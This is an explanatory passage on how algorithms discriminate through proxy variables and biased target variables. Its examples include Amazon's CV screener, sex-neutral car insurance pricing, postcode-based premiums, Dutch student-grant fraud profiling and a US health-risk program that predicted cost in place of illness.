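Amazon's engineers ran into redundant encoding in the language of CVs. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five people who knew of the project, describes software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, had been working on it since 2014. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past CVs. Amazon had received those CVs over ten years, mostly from men.

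By 2015 the company had realised that the models did not treat men and women alike for software and other technical jobs. The models marked down graduates of two women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

The word "women's" works like the magazine in the invented town. It identifies sex precisely, but many women's CVs don't contain it. The verbs are much weaker clues, but any CV may contain several of them. Amazon edited the models to be neutral towards the terms it had found, but they might still have discriminated among applicants in other ways. A developer can find "women's" by reading a list of penalised words. "Executed" is harder to spot because it is an ordinary word on an engineer's CV, and its connection with sex appears only when somebody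 compares men's CVs with women's.

Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because the models were biased and partly because they recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with results close to random. The sources said that recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its output. The case is good evidence of how a model can recover sex from text, but not of how much harm this model did, because there are no public figures for the size of the penalties or the number of women they affected.

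### Car insurance after the Test-Achats ruling

A 2004 EU directive let member states allow different insurance premiums for men and women if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged this exception. On 1 March 2011 the European Court of Justice declared it invalid from 21 December 2012, according to a case summary by FRA, the EU's agency for fundamental rights. For contracts made after that date, insurers may not use sex to calculate an individual's premium, according to EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority. Britain applied the ruling by amending its Equality Act and kept the rule after leaving the EU.

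Sex had mattered most for young drivers. *Risk based pricing*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, notes that young men make more and larger claims than young women in every EU country, and that British men and women aged 40 paid the same. A 2011 press release by the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries gives average British quotes of £2,976 for men aged 17 to 20 and £1,694 for women of that age, so men were quoted about 75% more. Before the ruling, Oxera had forecast that a ban would raise young women's premiums by up to 25% on average.

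At first, prices moved as expected. Insurance Age's *Young women drivers impacted by EU gender directive* (2013) reports that average quotes for women aged 17 to 20 rose by 16.4% between September and December 2012, while quotes for men of that age fell by 10.7%. Changes of that size would have cut the 2011 difference from about 75% to about 35%. The longer-term effect is less certain. Gil-Bazo (2016), in *Did Europe increase the price of insurance for women?*, cites a study by the comparison site GoCompare of seven million quotes from November 2012 to November 2013. Only women aged 17 to 20 saw a rise, and it was just £9 because premiums were falling across the market.

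Men still pay more for car insurance on average, and several writers have said that the ban widened the gap. *Protecting the Protected Group* repeats this claim, and Auto Express' *Men pay £101 more for car insurance than women* described a growing gap, with men paying £812 and women £711. But the comparison depends on the baseline. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries quoted one from the comparison site Confused.com, and Insurance Times' *"Carmageddon" yet to emerge ahead of EU Gender Directive* reported another from its rival MoneySupermarket. The latest figures are from Confused.com's *Has car insurance gone up?* (2026).

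| Date and comparison site | Men | Women | Gap | Gap as a share of women's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2011, Confused.com | £728 | £655 | £73 | 11% |
| 2012, MoneySupermarket | £536 | £425 | £111 | 26% |
| September 2026, Confused.com | £764 | £628 | £136 | 22% |

The gap has roughly doubled against the first baseline. It has grown by £25 against the second, but shrunk as a share of women's premiums. None of these figures compares men and women who drive the same car over the same distance. Confused.com's *Car insurance price index* (2026) averages the five best quotes for each enquiry, so the result also changes with the mix of people who use the site.

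Confused.com attributes the remaining gap to factors such as claims history, mileage, occupation and type of car. It also says that men are more likely to drive expensive cars with large engines. Part of the gap may therefore be a fair price for driving further in a costlier car, and part may be omitted-variable bias. *Gender and insurance*, an article in Oxera's bulletin *Agenda*, gives an example of 100 women, 70 of whom drive a 1-litre car, and 100 men, 70 of whom drive a 3-litre car. In this example, the larger engine doubles the price of insurance, and so does being male.

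Suppose an insurer charges women £300 for a 1-litre car and £600 for a 3-litre car, and charges men twice as much. If it may no longer use sex but must collect the same total for each type of car, it would have to charge everyone £390 for a 1-litre car and £1,020 for a 3-litre car. The larger engine now costs 2.6 times as much to insure instead of twice as much, because its price includes part of the old charge for being male. A woman with a 3-litre car pays £420 more than before, and a man with a 1-litre car pays £210 less.

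Insurers could give more weight to occupation in the same way. The law firm Pinsent Masons warned them that relying more heavily on it after the ruling might amount to indirect discrimination. If builders crashed more often and paid more as a result, the extra cost would fall mainly on men, because most builders are men. Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance* argues that occupation does not stand in for sex. Insurers had used occupation as a risk factor before the ban, and the article notes that it has shortcomings and needs to be combined with other factors, such as postcode, age and driving experience.

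Both could be partly right. A person's job can affect how far and at what hours they drive, so insurers have a legitimate reason to give it some weight. But the ban gave them no reason to change that weight. If typically male jobs became more expensive to insure than typically female ones just as the ban took effect, omitted-variable bias would be a likely cause, and an insurer could produce it by refitting its model without the sex column. Pinsent Masons also gave a more blatant example of a substitute, shoe size, which tracks sex and has no obvious connection with driving.

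A person's title would be another nearly perfect substitute for sex. The consumer organisation Which? published average quotes from early 2025 of £1,695 for "Mr", £1,331 for "Miss", £863 for "Mrs" and £720 for "Ms". These figures do not show that insurers price by title, because people who choose "Miss" are likely to be younger than those who choose "Mrs", and young drivers pay much more whatever their sex.

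### When blindness works

The extra weight on the postcode in the invented town equalled the effect of S multiplied by the difference in make-up between the two areas. If either number is zero, the postcode gains no extra weight. Suppose half of each group lived in the South. A blind model would then score every Northerner at 0.10 and every Southerner at 0.13, and any cut-off would refuse the same share of both groups. Removing S therefore works well when a model has few inputs and none of them, alone or in combination, predicts S. If S has no effect of its own, removing it does not change the scores, but the groups can still fare differently if a larger share of one group lives in the South.

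Deletion also works on a hard filter. If a firm removes a hand-written rule, such as iTutorGroup's rule against older women, the software does not replace it. Deleting an input from a learned model is different because training can use any remaining inputs that reduce the model's errors, including stand-ins for the deleted one.

Hiding race or sex can also help when people make the decisions. *Testing discrimination in practice*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes an experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent American employers pairs of fictitious CVs that differed only in the name. Applicants with White-sounding names got 50% more replies than those with Black-sounding names, an advantage equal to about eight more years of experience. Employers can't react to a name they never see, and a busy recruiter is less likely than a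 trained model to infer someone's race from hundreds of weak clues.

The chapter qualifies what this experiment measured, because employers may also have taken the names as signs of social class. It also distinguishes testing whether people use S from testing the effect of hiding S from them. A journal could run the second kind of test by randomly choosing which papers to send to referees without the authors' names. Sapiezynski and colleagues in effect ran such a test on Facebook's algorithm.

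Leaving S out of a learned model may still be worthwhile. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, start from the fact that models trained on the same data can be about equally accurate and still make different decisions. They also show that a model that uses S can produce a larger gap in decisions than the gap in the underlying outcomes, because a cut-off can turn a modest difference in scores into opposite decisions. The invented town is an extreme case. Average recorded risk is 5.3% in A and 17.7% in B, a gap of about 12 points, but the lender that used S refused nobody in A and everybody in B. Without S, the gap in refusals fell from 100 points to 80.

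Across several datasets, protected attributes and types of model, Höltgen and Oliver found that blind models could be almost as accurate as models that used the protected attribute, with significantly smaller gaps between groups. They found the same for a model that assigned unemployed people to job training in a European country. Austrian officials had defended using gender in a similar system by saying that its predictions reflected people's real chances in the labour market. Höltgen and Oliver reply that a dataset doesn't determine a single true set of chances, and that anyone who wants to use a protected attribute should have to give a clear reason.

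*Protecting the Protected Group* shows that withholding group membership from a lender can leave both groups and the lender worse off if a feature means different things in different groups. Suppose that people who have recently moved house repay two-thirds of the time in group A and one-third of the time in group B, and that these rates are reversed for people who have not moved. If the groups are the same size and half of each has moved, a lender that doesn't know applicants' groups would estimate a 50% chance of repayment for everyone. If it needs a 60% chance to break even, it lends to nobody. A lender that knew each applicant's group could profitably lend to half of each group. Such a complete reversal is probably rare, but the kidney equations were a milder case, in which the same creatinine level went with a higher average GFR in Black patients than in others.

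## What have postcodes and other stand-ins done in practice?

The postcode became the standard example of a proxy because of redlining, which American lenders and insurers used to turn away Black customers for much of the twentieth century. The name comes from maps on which officials and lenders marked in red the areas they considered too risky for mortgages. When a federal agency graded neighbourhoods in the 1930s, its assessors treated the presence of Black residents as a reason for a low grade. Race was therefore an explicit criterion in drawing the map, but anyone who used it later needed only an address.

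Some organisations have adopted stand-ins to exclude a group, some have picked a convenient criterion without checking whom it would affect, and some have left the choice to a model. A rejected applicant can rarely tell which happened, and the public record often doesn't show it either.

### Neighbourhoods chosen to exclude

The life insurer MetLife's switch from race to area is well documented. ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* summarises what New York's insurance regulators reported in 2002. In the 1880s the company refused to insure Black people. Later it required extra medical examinations from minority applicants and sold them substandard policies. In the 1960s, as insurers stopped asking applicants their race, MetLife began dividing cities into areas and applied stricter criteria where minorities lived. The timing is strong evidence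 that the company meant area to stand in for race. In 2002 it agreed to pay up to $160 million in compensation.

A single refusal proves much less. In 1940 the insurer Travelers refused to cover the car of Thurgood Marshall, a young lawyer who later became a Supreme Court justice. The company told him the reason was his address in a "congested area", Harlem, and not his race. Marshall wrote to a friend that it was "practically impossible to work out a court case", because insurers usually gave some technical ground. Crowded streets do cause accidents, so the explanation might have been true. Testing it would have required comparing Harlem with equally crowded white districts.

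### Criteria that nobody tested

The lender Earnest's use of college default rates began as a guess about what would predict default. The Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes the company's early model for refinancing student loans as a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen. An applicant's college contributed a subscore, and a higher total brought better loan terms. The state alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. Company policy required a written certificate that each new criterion met its fair lending rules, but the compliance officer allegedly never received one. The law firm Hudson Cook, in *No AI Law No Problem*, reads the state as objecting to the lack of testing, not to the use of public default figures as such.

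Earnest stopped using the variable in September 2017. Until June 2023, its immigration rule automatically rejected anyone without at least a green card, the US permit for permanent residence, before anyone assessed their ability to repay. The allegations, which Earnest denied, include no figure for either disparity.

Applicants could hardly have discovered the college variable themselves. American lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons, but the state alleged that some versions of Earnest's drop-down list of reasons left out some educational variables, so staff picked another reason. It also alleged that Earnest designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate its refinancing decisions. The effects of the early choices could therefore have outlasted the variable, much as the program at St George's reproduced its selectors' prejudices.

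Amazon's first same-day delivery zones raised a similar problem, though they involved no lending or scoring. In April 2016 Bloomberg compared the zones with census data and found that in Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live where the service was available. In Boston the zone surrounded the mostly Black neighbourhood of Roxbury but excluded it. Amazon replied that demographics had played no part. It said it had started with ZIP codes (the American equivalent of postcodes) that had many Prime subscribers, and had also considered distance to its warehouses.

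That explanation is plausible, but membership of a paid programme is likely to correlate with income, which in a segregated city also correlates with race. Distance can't explain Roxbury's exclusion, since Amazon was already delivering to the neighbourhoods around it. Within weeks the company announced it would extend the service to Roxbury, the Bronx and the South Side of Chicago. Nothing in the public record suggests that Amazon drew the zones to avoid Black customers.

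Auditors have examined the Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, much more thoroughly. Students in the Netherlands who live away from their parents can get a larger grant, by about €200 a month according to DutchNews.nl (2024), and some claimed it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023 DUO looked for them with a fixed points system, which Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues describe in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025). The system used only the student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents scored more points, on a scale from 0 to 180. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk, and staff then decided whom to investigate.

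In June 2023 journalists reported that more than 95% of students who appealed against DUO's decisions had a migration background. A spokesman told the broadcaster NOS that the agency did not know students' backgrounds and did not select on them, according to DutchNews.nl (2023). He added that DUO had not formally evaluated its fraud strategy since 2012. The points system had no field for ethnicity or nationality, which also meant that DUO could not have found the disparity in its own records.

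Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied totals for the audit from its data on where people and their parents were born. Holstege and colleagues used software to sort 214,599 students from 2014 into groups based only on the three criteria and the resulting risk ratings. They then estimated how many students in each group had a non-European migration background, meaning that the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

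| Typical members of the group | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Vocational students near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The last column contains estimates because the statistics office did not release data on individuals. Across all students, DUO's system was about twice as likely to label those with a non-European background as high-risk, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024).

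The three criteria did not contribute equally to the bias in the scores, which Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* traces to vocational education and distance. Giving extra points to younger students would, on its own, have worked in favour of students with a non-European background, who were more common in the older age groups. Combined with distance, however, youth could also indicate migration background, since students with a non-European background were heavily overrepresented among 15- to 18-year-olds living within a kilometre of their parents.

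PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) reports that DUO gave some students higher risk scores without proper justification and did not evaluate how the algorithm performed. Distance from home may have seemed a sensible clue to fraud, since a student has less reason to rent a room nearby. Algorithm Audit does not suggest that anyone at DUO deliberately targeted the students who received higher scores.

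Algorithm Audit found that staff then reinforced the bias when they manually selected students for checks. Even among students with a low risk score, those of non-European descent got more home visits. Staff counted living with a brother or an aunt as a potential sign of fraud, although the law allowed such students to claim the larger grant. The checks uncovered more wrongly paid grants among students with a non-European background, but Algorithm Audit attributes this mainly to inspecting them too often. Treating those results as proof of higher risk could have started the same cycle that critics saw in the Home Office's visa tool.

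The Dutch government apologised in spring 2024. That October a Dutch court ruled that evidence from a control process that indirectly discriminates is invalid. In November the education minister announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students, at most about €6,100 each on average. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) classes DUO's profiling as discrimination by both race and socio-economic status, and discusses plans to reintroduce risk profiling.

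### Car insurance priced by area

Area is harder to assess as a criterion in car insurance, because traffic, theft and vandalism vary from place to place. Most American car insurers base part of the premium on the area where the owner keeps the car. They say they do not collect data on race and that higher prices in minority neighbourhoods reflect higher claims.

ProPublica and the magazine *Consumer Reports* tested that claim in 2017. According to ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices*, the reporters used the same driver profile throughout: a 30-year-old woman teacher with a clean record and a 2016 Toyota Camry. They collected quotes for her liability insurance, which covers harm to other people and their property. They then compared each ZIP code's quotes with the average amount that insurers there had paid in liability claims per insured car. Only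 California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied the claims data.

In Illinois, 33 of 34 companies charged over 10% more, on average, in mostly minority ZIP codes than in equally risky white ones. The same was true of 9 of 18 companies in Texas and 8 of 21 in California, but only in the riskiest areas. In Missouri, 21 of 25 companies had disparities that risk did not seem to explain. In Chicago, for example, insurers had paid out about $172 a year per car in mostly minority East Garfield Park and $216 in largely white Lake View, yet Geico's subsidiary quoted the same driver $409 in East Garfield Park and $338 in Lake View.

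California's insurance department objected that one company's losses in a ZIP code can differ a lot from the industry average, so a price that looks unfair might match that company's own losses. ProPublica could check this for only one insurer, Nationwide, which had disclosed its losses in California. The gap at its subsidiary Allied grew from 14% to 21% when the reporters used Nationwide's own figures, which is evidence against the objection, though from a single company.

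Allstate Indemnity's gap was 42% across Illinois but only 1.5% within Chicago, although eight other companies had gaps above 10% in the city. One reason for the difference is a 1972 state law that requires each insurer to charge a single price for bodily injury cover throughout Chicago. Another may be that the statewide gap partly reflects price differences between city districts and small towns, which could arise for reasons that average claims do not capture.

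A newer analysis of the Illinois quotes allows for part of this. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, note that the average premium was $482 in mostly minority ZIP codes and $356 elsewhere, a difference of 35.5%, while claims costs were only 11.6% higher. If premiums had risen in proportion to claims, the first figure would have been about $397. For each company they then fitted

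log P = a + bM + c·log R + dC,

where P is the premium, R is the average claims cost in the ZIP code, M is 1 if at least half of the residents are not white, and C is 1 if the ZIP code is in Chicago. The number e^b is then the ratio between prices in minority and white areas with the same claims cost. It was above 1 for all 34 companies and ranged from 1.09 to 1.43, which at the average premium means $34 to $158 more a year.

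Huang and Hooker also fitted each company's prices without M. At 16 of the 34 companies, this changed the apparent effect of claims costs by more than 10%, so part of the apparent charge for risk reflected who lived in the area. They present the results as an illustration of their method, not a verdict on any insurer. The quotes are the ones ProPublica collected, so they are not evidence about prices in 2026.

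In 2019 Michigan went further than Illinois and banned insurers from pricing by ZIP code. An investigation by The Markup and Outlier Media found that companies still charged the state's highest rates in the neighbourhoods with the most Black residents. The Markup's *Why Stopping Algorithmic Inequality Requires Taking Race Into Account* points to insurance scores, which draw on customers' credit information and which companies are still allowed to use. In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, reported that such scores probably made Black and Hispanic drivers pay relatively more. The high rates may be another case of redundant encoding, but they could also reflect higher claims costs, and the prices alone do not show how much each contributes.

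The same argument arose in Britain in 2022, when the charity Citizens Advice reported what it called an ethnicity penalty. Among 18,000 people who came to it for help with debt in 2021, people of colour paid on average £250 a year more for car insurance than white people. The charity also commissioned 649 test quotes in eight postcodes, keeping most of the driver's details the same. Quotes were at least £280 higher in postcodes where over half of the residents were people of colour. Differences in crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density did not explain the gap, although eight postcodes are too few to separate such influences reliably.

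The Independent's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice* reports the charity's concern that 26% of people of colour in England lived in postcodes with higher insurance prices, compared with 2% of white people. Citizens Advice had pointed out that everyone in those postcodes pays the higher price. The article quotes the Association of British Insurers' reply that insurers never use ethnicity, and that two people of different ethnicities pay the same if their postcode and other details are the same. This reply answers a charge of direct bias, which Citizens Advice had not made.

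Later studies found similar gaps. In *Discriminatory Pricing*, Hann, Lynn and colleagues (2023) repeated the analysis of debt clients for Citizens Advice and estimated annual costs of £864 for people of colour and £616 for white people, after allowing for age, gender and income. BBC Verify asked insurers for quotes for the same driver at 6,000 English addresses. Quotes were a third higher in some of the areas with the largest minority populations, according to Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance*. But neither study had claims data, so neither could test the insurers' main defence.

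Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers, could demand that data. In December 2025 it published *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, in which Barakov, Barrett and colleagues analysed 6.1 million policies. They matched each policy to the ethnic make-up of an area with 1,000 to 3,000 residents and compared premiums after allowing for the insurer's expected claims cost, the driver's age, whether the area was urban or rural, and policy details. The last column of the table shows the difference in premium that these factors left unexplained, relative to a hypothetical area where everyone was white.

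| Place | Residents from ethnic minorities | Average premium | Unexplained part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 |
| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £22 |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £24 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

Without these adjustments, the difference for Luton was almost £300, so expected claims and the other factors accounted for about nine-tenths of it. The small remainder increases steadily with the minority share of the population. Graeme Reynolds, the FCA's director of competition, wrote in *Motor insurance pricing and local area ethnicity* that the regulator does not know the cause and probably cannot find out. He suggested that some insurers may leave motoring convictions out of their expected claims but still include them in the price, or may charge extra where their estimates are less certain.

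The main weakness of the FCA's analysis is that it takes expected claims costs from the insurers' own models. If an insurer's model overestimated claims in Luton, the premium and the expected cost would both be too high, and the analysis would count the excess as risk. Using the claims that insurers actually paid would avoid this problem, but 53% of those figures were missing or zero, partly because most drivers make no claim in a given year. Barakov and colleagues therefore made a rougher check. The gap between expected and actual costs was about the same everywhere except in the tenth of areas with the largest minority populations, where it was slightly larger. When they left out the zeros, actual costs rose faster than expected costs as the minority share increased, which would support the insurers.

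The American and British results differ partly because the researchers measured risk differently. Industry-wide claims, used in Illinois, do not depend on any one insurer's model, but they can make a company look unfair if its customers crash more often than average. Insurers' own estimates, used in Britain, fit each company's customers but could hide a mistake the company's model makes about an area. The British data are newer, far larger and include each driver's age and policy, so they are the better evidence about prices in Britain. They suggest that most of the ethnicity penalty follows insurers' estimates of risk, but they do not show whether drivers with clean records should pay for their neighbours' claims.

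Citizens Advice has accepted much of the FCA's result. In a July 2026 letter to MPs, it welcomed the research but regretted that no help had followed for people who face higher costs. It also warned that AI and more personalised pricing could widen the differences (summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Citizens Advice on consumer finance follow-up*, 2026).

### Patterns found by software, and the magazine question

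Software can also draw the areas. California lets car insurers combine thinly populated ZIP codes, which tend to be whiter, with neighbouring ones that they choose. The companies with the largest disparities there used this option, and ProPublica found that some of them drew the groups with k-means, an algorithm that sorts places by similarity. Risky rural ZIP codes could then be assigned their group's lower average risk, so part of the disparity may have been a discount for white areas. This could happen without anyone looking at race, although people had chosen the algorithm and decided to group the areas.

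When a model learns a stand-in from its data, as Amazon's recruitment software did with the word "women's", outsiders usually need access to the model to prove it. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports asked dozens of cities for the systems they used to look for welfare fraud. Only Rotterdam handed over its model, source code and training data, which the reporters used to show that the model gave higher risk scores to women, parents and people with roommates. The higher scores for women were not proxy bias, because sex was a direct input. The other cities' refusals may explain why the public record contains far more stand-ins that people chose than ones that models learned.

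Records of what people buy and read would give such a model plenty of data. In *Data Brokers* (2014), the FTC examined nine companies that collect and sell information about consumers, including purchase histories from shops and catalogue firms. Two of the brokers' marketing categories, "Urban Scramble" and "Mobile Mixers", contained high concentrations of Black and Latino people on low incomes. The FTC warned that a category created for advertising could be put to other uses. For example, an insurer might treat people listed as motorcycle enthusiasts as bad risks, though the FTC did not report an insurer doing so.

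The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2010 that the American arm of the insurer Aviva had tested a model on 60,000 recent life insurance applicants, using data that came partly from consumer marketing. Data companies' files at the time included catalogue purchases and magazine subscriptions. Aviva found that the model's results were persuasively close to those of its traditional methods, which relied on medical tests. Aviva wanted to estimate health more cheaply, and the test did not show whether the model treated racial or religious groups differently.

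There appears to be no documented case of an organisation using magazine subscriptions to exclude people of a particular race, sex or religion. Subscriptions are a good illustration of how a proxy could work, but the evidence for them is much weaker than for postcodes. The nearest documented equivalent is the "Hijab Fashion" interest in Facebook's old advertising menu, since what people do on a website can reveal much the same things as a subscription list.

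## Can the goal itself be biased, even when every input is acceptable?

A model's target variable is often a measurable substitute for what its engineers really want to predict. A hospital wants to know who will need the most care and a court wants to know who will commit another crime, but the available records contain bills and arrests. If the target misses the real aim by more in one group than in another, an accurate model will reproduce the difference, even if nobody could object to any of its inputs. (Engineers often call such a target a "proxy" as well, but it stands in for an outcome and not for a protected characteristic.)

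### Errors that depend on the group

Let Y be the recorded outcome, as before, and let Y* be the true outcome that the engineers care about. Then

Y = Y* + e,

where e is the error in the record. If e is random and averages zero in both groups, the errors largely cancel out once there are enough examples. If the average of e depends on S, they do not. With more data, the model's prediction gets closer to the average recorded outcome for people with the same features, and that average includes the error.

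Suppose a clinic wants to offer extra help to its sickest patients and chooses them with a model that predicts next year's medical bills. In group A, each chronic illness leads to £1,000 of treatment a year. Members of group B find it harder to get appointments, so each illness leads to only £700 of treatment. As a measure of illness, B's bills are therefore £300 too low for every illness.

| Chronic illnesses | Yearly bill in A | Yearly bill in B |
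|---|---|---|
| 3 | £3,000 | £2,100 |
| 4 | £4,000 | £2,800 |
| 5 | £5,000 | £3,500 |
| 6 | £6,000 | £4,200 |

If the clinic helps everyone with a predicted bill of at least £4,000, members of A qualify with four illnesses, but members of B need six. The model does not need data on anyone's group, because last year's bill predicts next year's perfectly. Records from another million patients would only confirm the figures in the table. A test on new patients would find no mistakes, since their bills contain the same shortfall.

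The error can also come from watching some groups more closely than others. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) gives the example of a factory that monitors some workers more strictly and so records more of their mistakes. In a lawsuit over layoffs at Meta, employees allege the opposite problem, that AI tools gave people on protected leave lower scores because there was less activity to measure, according to *Meta Faces Landmark Lawsuit Alleging AI Tools Targeted Disabled Workers for Layoffs* (Curl, 2026). In July 2026 a judge declined to block the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case, according to *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026).

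### Cost in place of illness

The clinic is a simplified version of a real case. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which provides dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, organisations apply tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers knew the program's inputs and target as well as its output, which is usually all that outsiders see. They could also check its scores against patients' later medical records.

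The program did not use race. It took the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, and predicted each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the extra care if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked family doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The main sample, from 2013 to 2015, consisted of insured patients, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Those comparisons used laboratory tests and blood pressure readings, so differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses cannot fully explain the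 gap.

In predicting cost, the program treated Black and White patients almost equally. At the median score, Black patients' subsequent care cost $5,147 and White patients' cost $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. They had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, work, childcare and distrust of the health system. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

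To estimate how many places Black patients lost because of this, the researchers simulated a selection without the gap in health. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real program would probably not reach that figure, because the simulation relied on how ill patients turned out to be, which nobody knows in advance, and it replaced only White patients with Black ones.

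A second experiment better shows what a hospital could achieve by changing the target. The researchers trained three new models, again without race as an input, and tested them on patients held out of training. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
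|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differed by no more than about four percentage points on any of the three outcomes, so an engineer who looked only at accuracy could have justified choosing any of them. But the Black share nearly doubled between the first and the last.

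Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The program's maker repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million insured patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. This is strong confirmation, because the company had no obvious interest in finding the problem and the data came from far more than one hospital. The company and the researchers then kept the inputs and the training method but replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions. When the study came out, they were working to include the improvement in a future version of the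 program.

### Arrests in place of crimes

Tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend usually learn from rearrest records. Police catch only some offenders, and they look harder in some places than others. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that policing in the United States tends to target poorer neighbourhoods, which biases crime data against Black citizens.

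Because of this error, giving a model more information can make it worse. Suppose there are two districts with 1,000 residents each, and in each, the same 200 people commit a crime every year. Police arrest half of the offenders each year in one district and a quarter in the other, and never arrest anyone innocent.

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| Residents with no arrest last year | 900 | 950 |
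| Offenders among them | 100 (11.1%) | 150 (15.8%) |
| Arrests among them next year | 50 (5.6%) | 37.5 on average (3.9%) |

Among people with no arrest last year, those in the heavily policed district are less likely to offend but more likely to be arrested. A model that uses district as an input will therefore predict arrests more accurately than one that doesn't, and will give higher risk scores to the group that is less likely to offend.

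*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) found the same effect in a simulation in which arrests depended on both behaviour and neighbourhood. A model that included neighbourhood always predicted arrests better than a simpler one, but under some conditions it predicted behaviour worse. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) sets out the resulting rule that engineers should leave out a feature if, after controlling for the other features, its correlations with the recorded and true outcomes have opposite signs. The rule is hard to apply because it requires data on the true outcome, and engineers use arrests because they lack that data.

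An audit that relies on arrests can miss the problem too. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) examined risk assessment tools using records of people arrested in Harris County, Texas. The racial bias looked fairly modest when it compared people with similar arrest histories. But people with the same number of arrests may have committed very different numbers of crimes. If police make an arrest for 20% of offences in one group and 10% in another, two arrests suggest about 10 offences in the first group and 20 in the second.

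The paper therefore used national surveys of drug use and crime victims to estimate how often each type of crime led to an arrest in each group, then divided the number of arrests by that rate. This gives auditors something other than police records to compare with the scores. The estimates still depend on people admitting to drug use and on victims describing offenders correctly.

### Why teams choose such targets

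Companies chose to predict cost largely for convenience. Insurers already hold detailed records of what patients cost, whereas health has many aspects and no single agreed measure. Predicting cost was also the industry standard. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used programs by how accurately they predicted costs. A company that switched to predicting illness would have looked worse in that comparison.

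Passi and Barocas observed similar pressures at CarCorp, which sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit. Its staff switched from predicting dealers' decisions to predicting whether someone's credit score was above 500. They wanted exact scores, but American law barred the company from getting them from credit bureaus without each person's consent. They considered buying extra data from Experian, a credit bureau, but would have had to pay for it before finding out whether it improved the model.

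The two targets would have affected borrowers differently. A model of dealers' decisions would have sent each person to the dealer most likely to finance them, which would have given almost everyone a chance but also copied any prejudice in the dealers' past choices. A model of credit scores might have introduced dealers to customers they had overlooked, but it would have excluded everyone with a score below 500, including people whom some dealers would have financed. Passi and Barocas do not think either target is obviously fairer.

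*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) suggests testing a proposed target by checking whether it predicts related outcomes. This test is useful, but medical cost would probably have passed it, since sicker patients cost more on average. The problem appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black patients with White patients. The related outcome also has to come from a different source than the target. Checking arrests against convictions, for example, would reveal little about offenders the police never caught.

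### Adverts aimed at clicks and low prices

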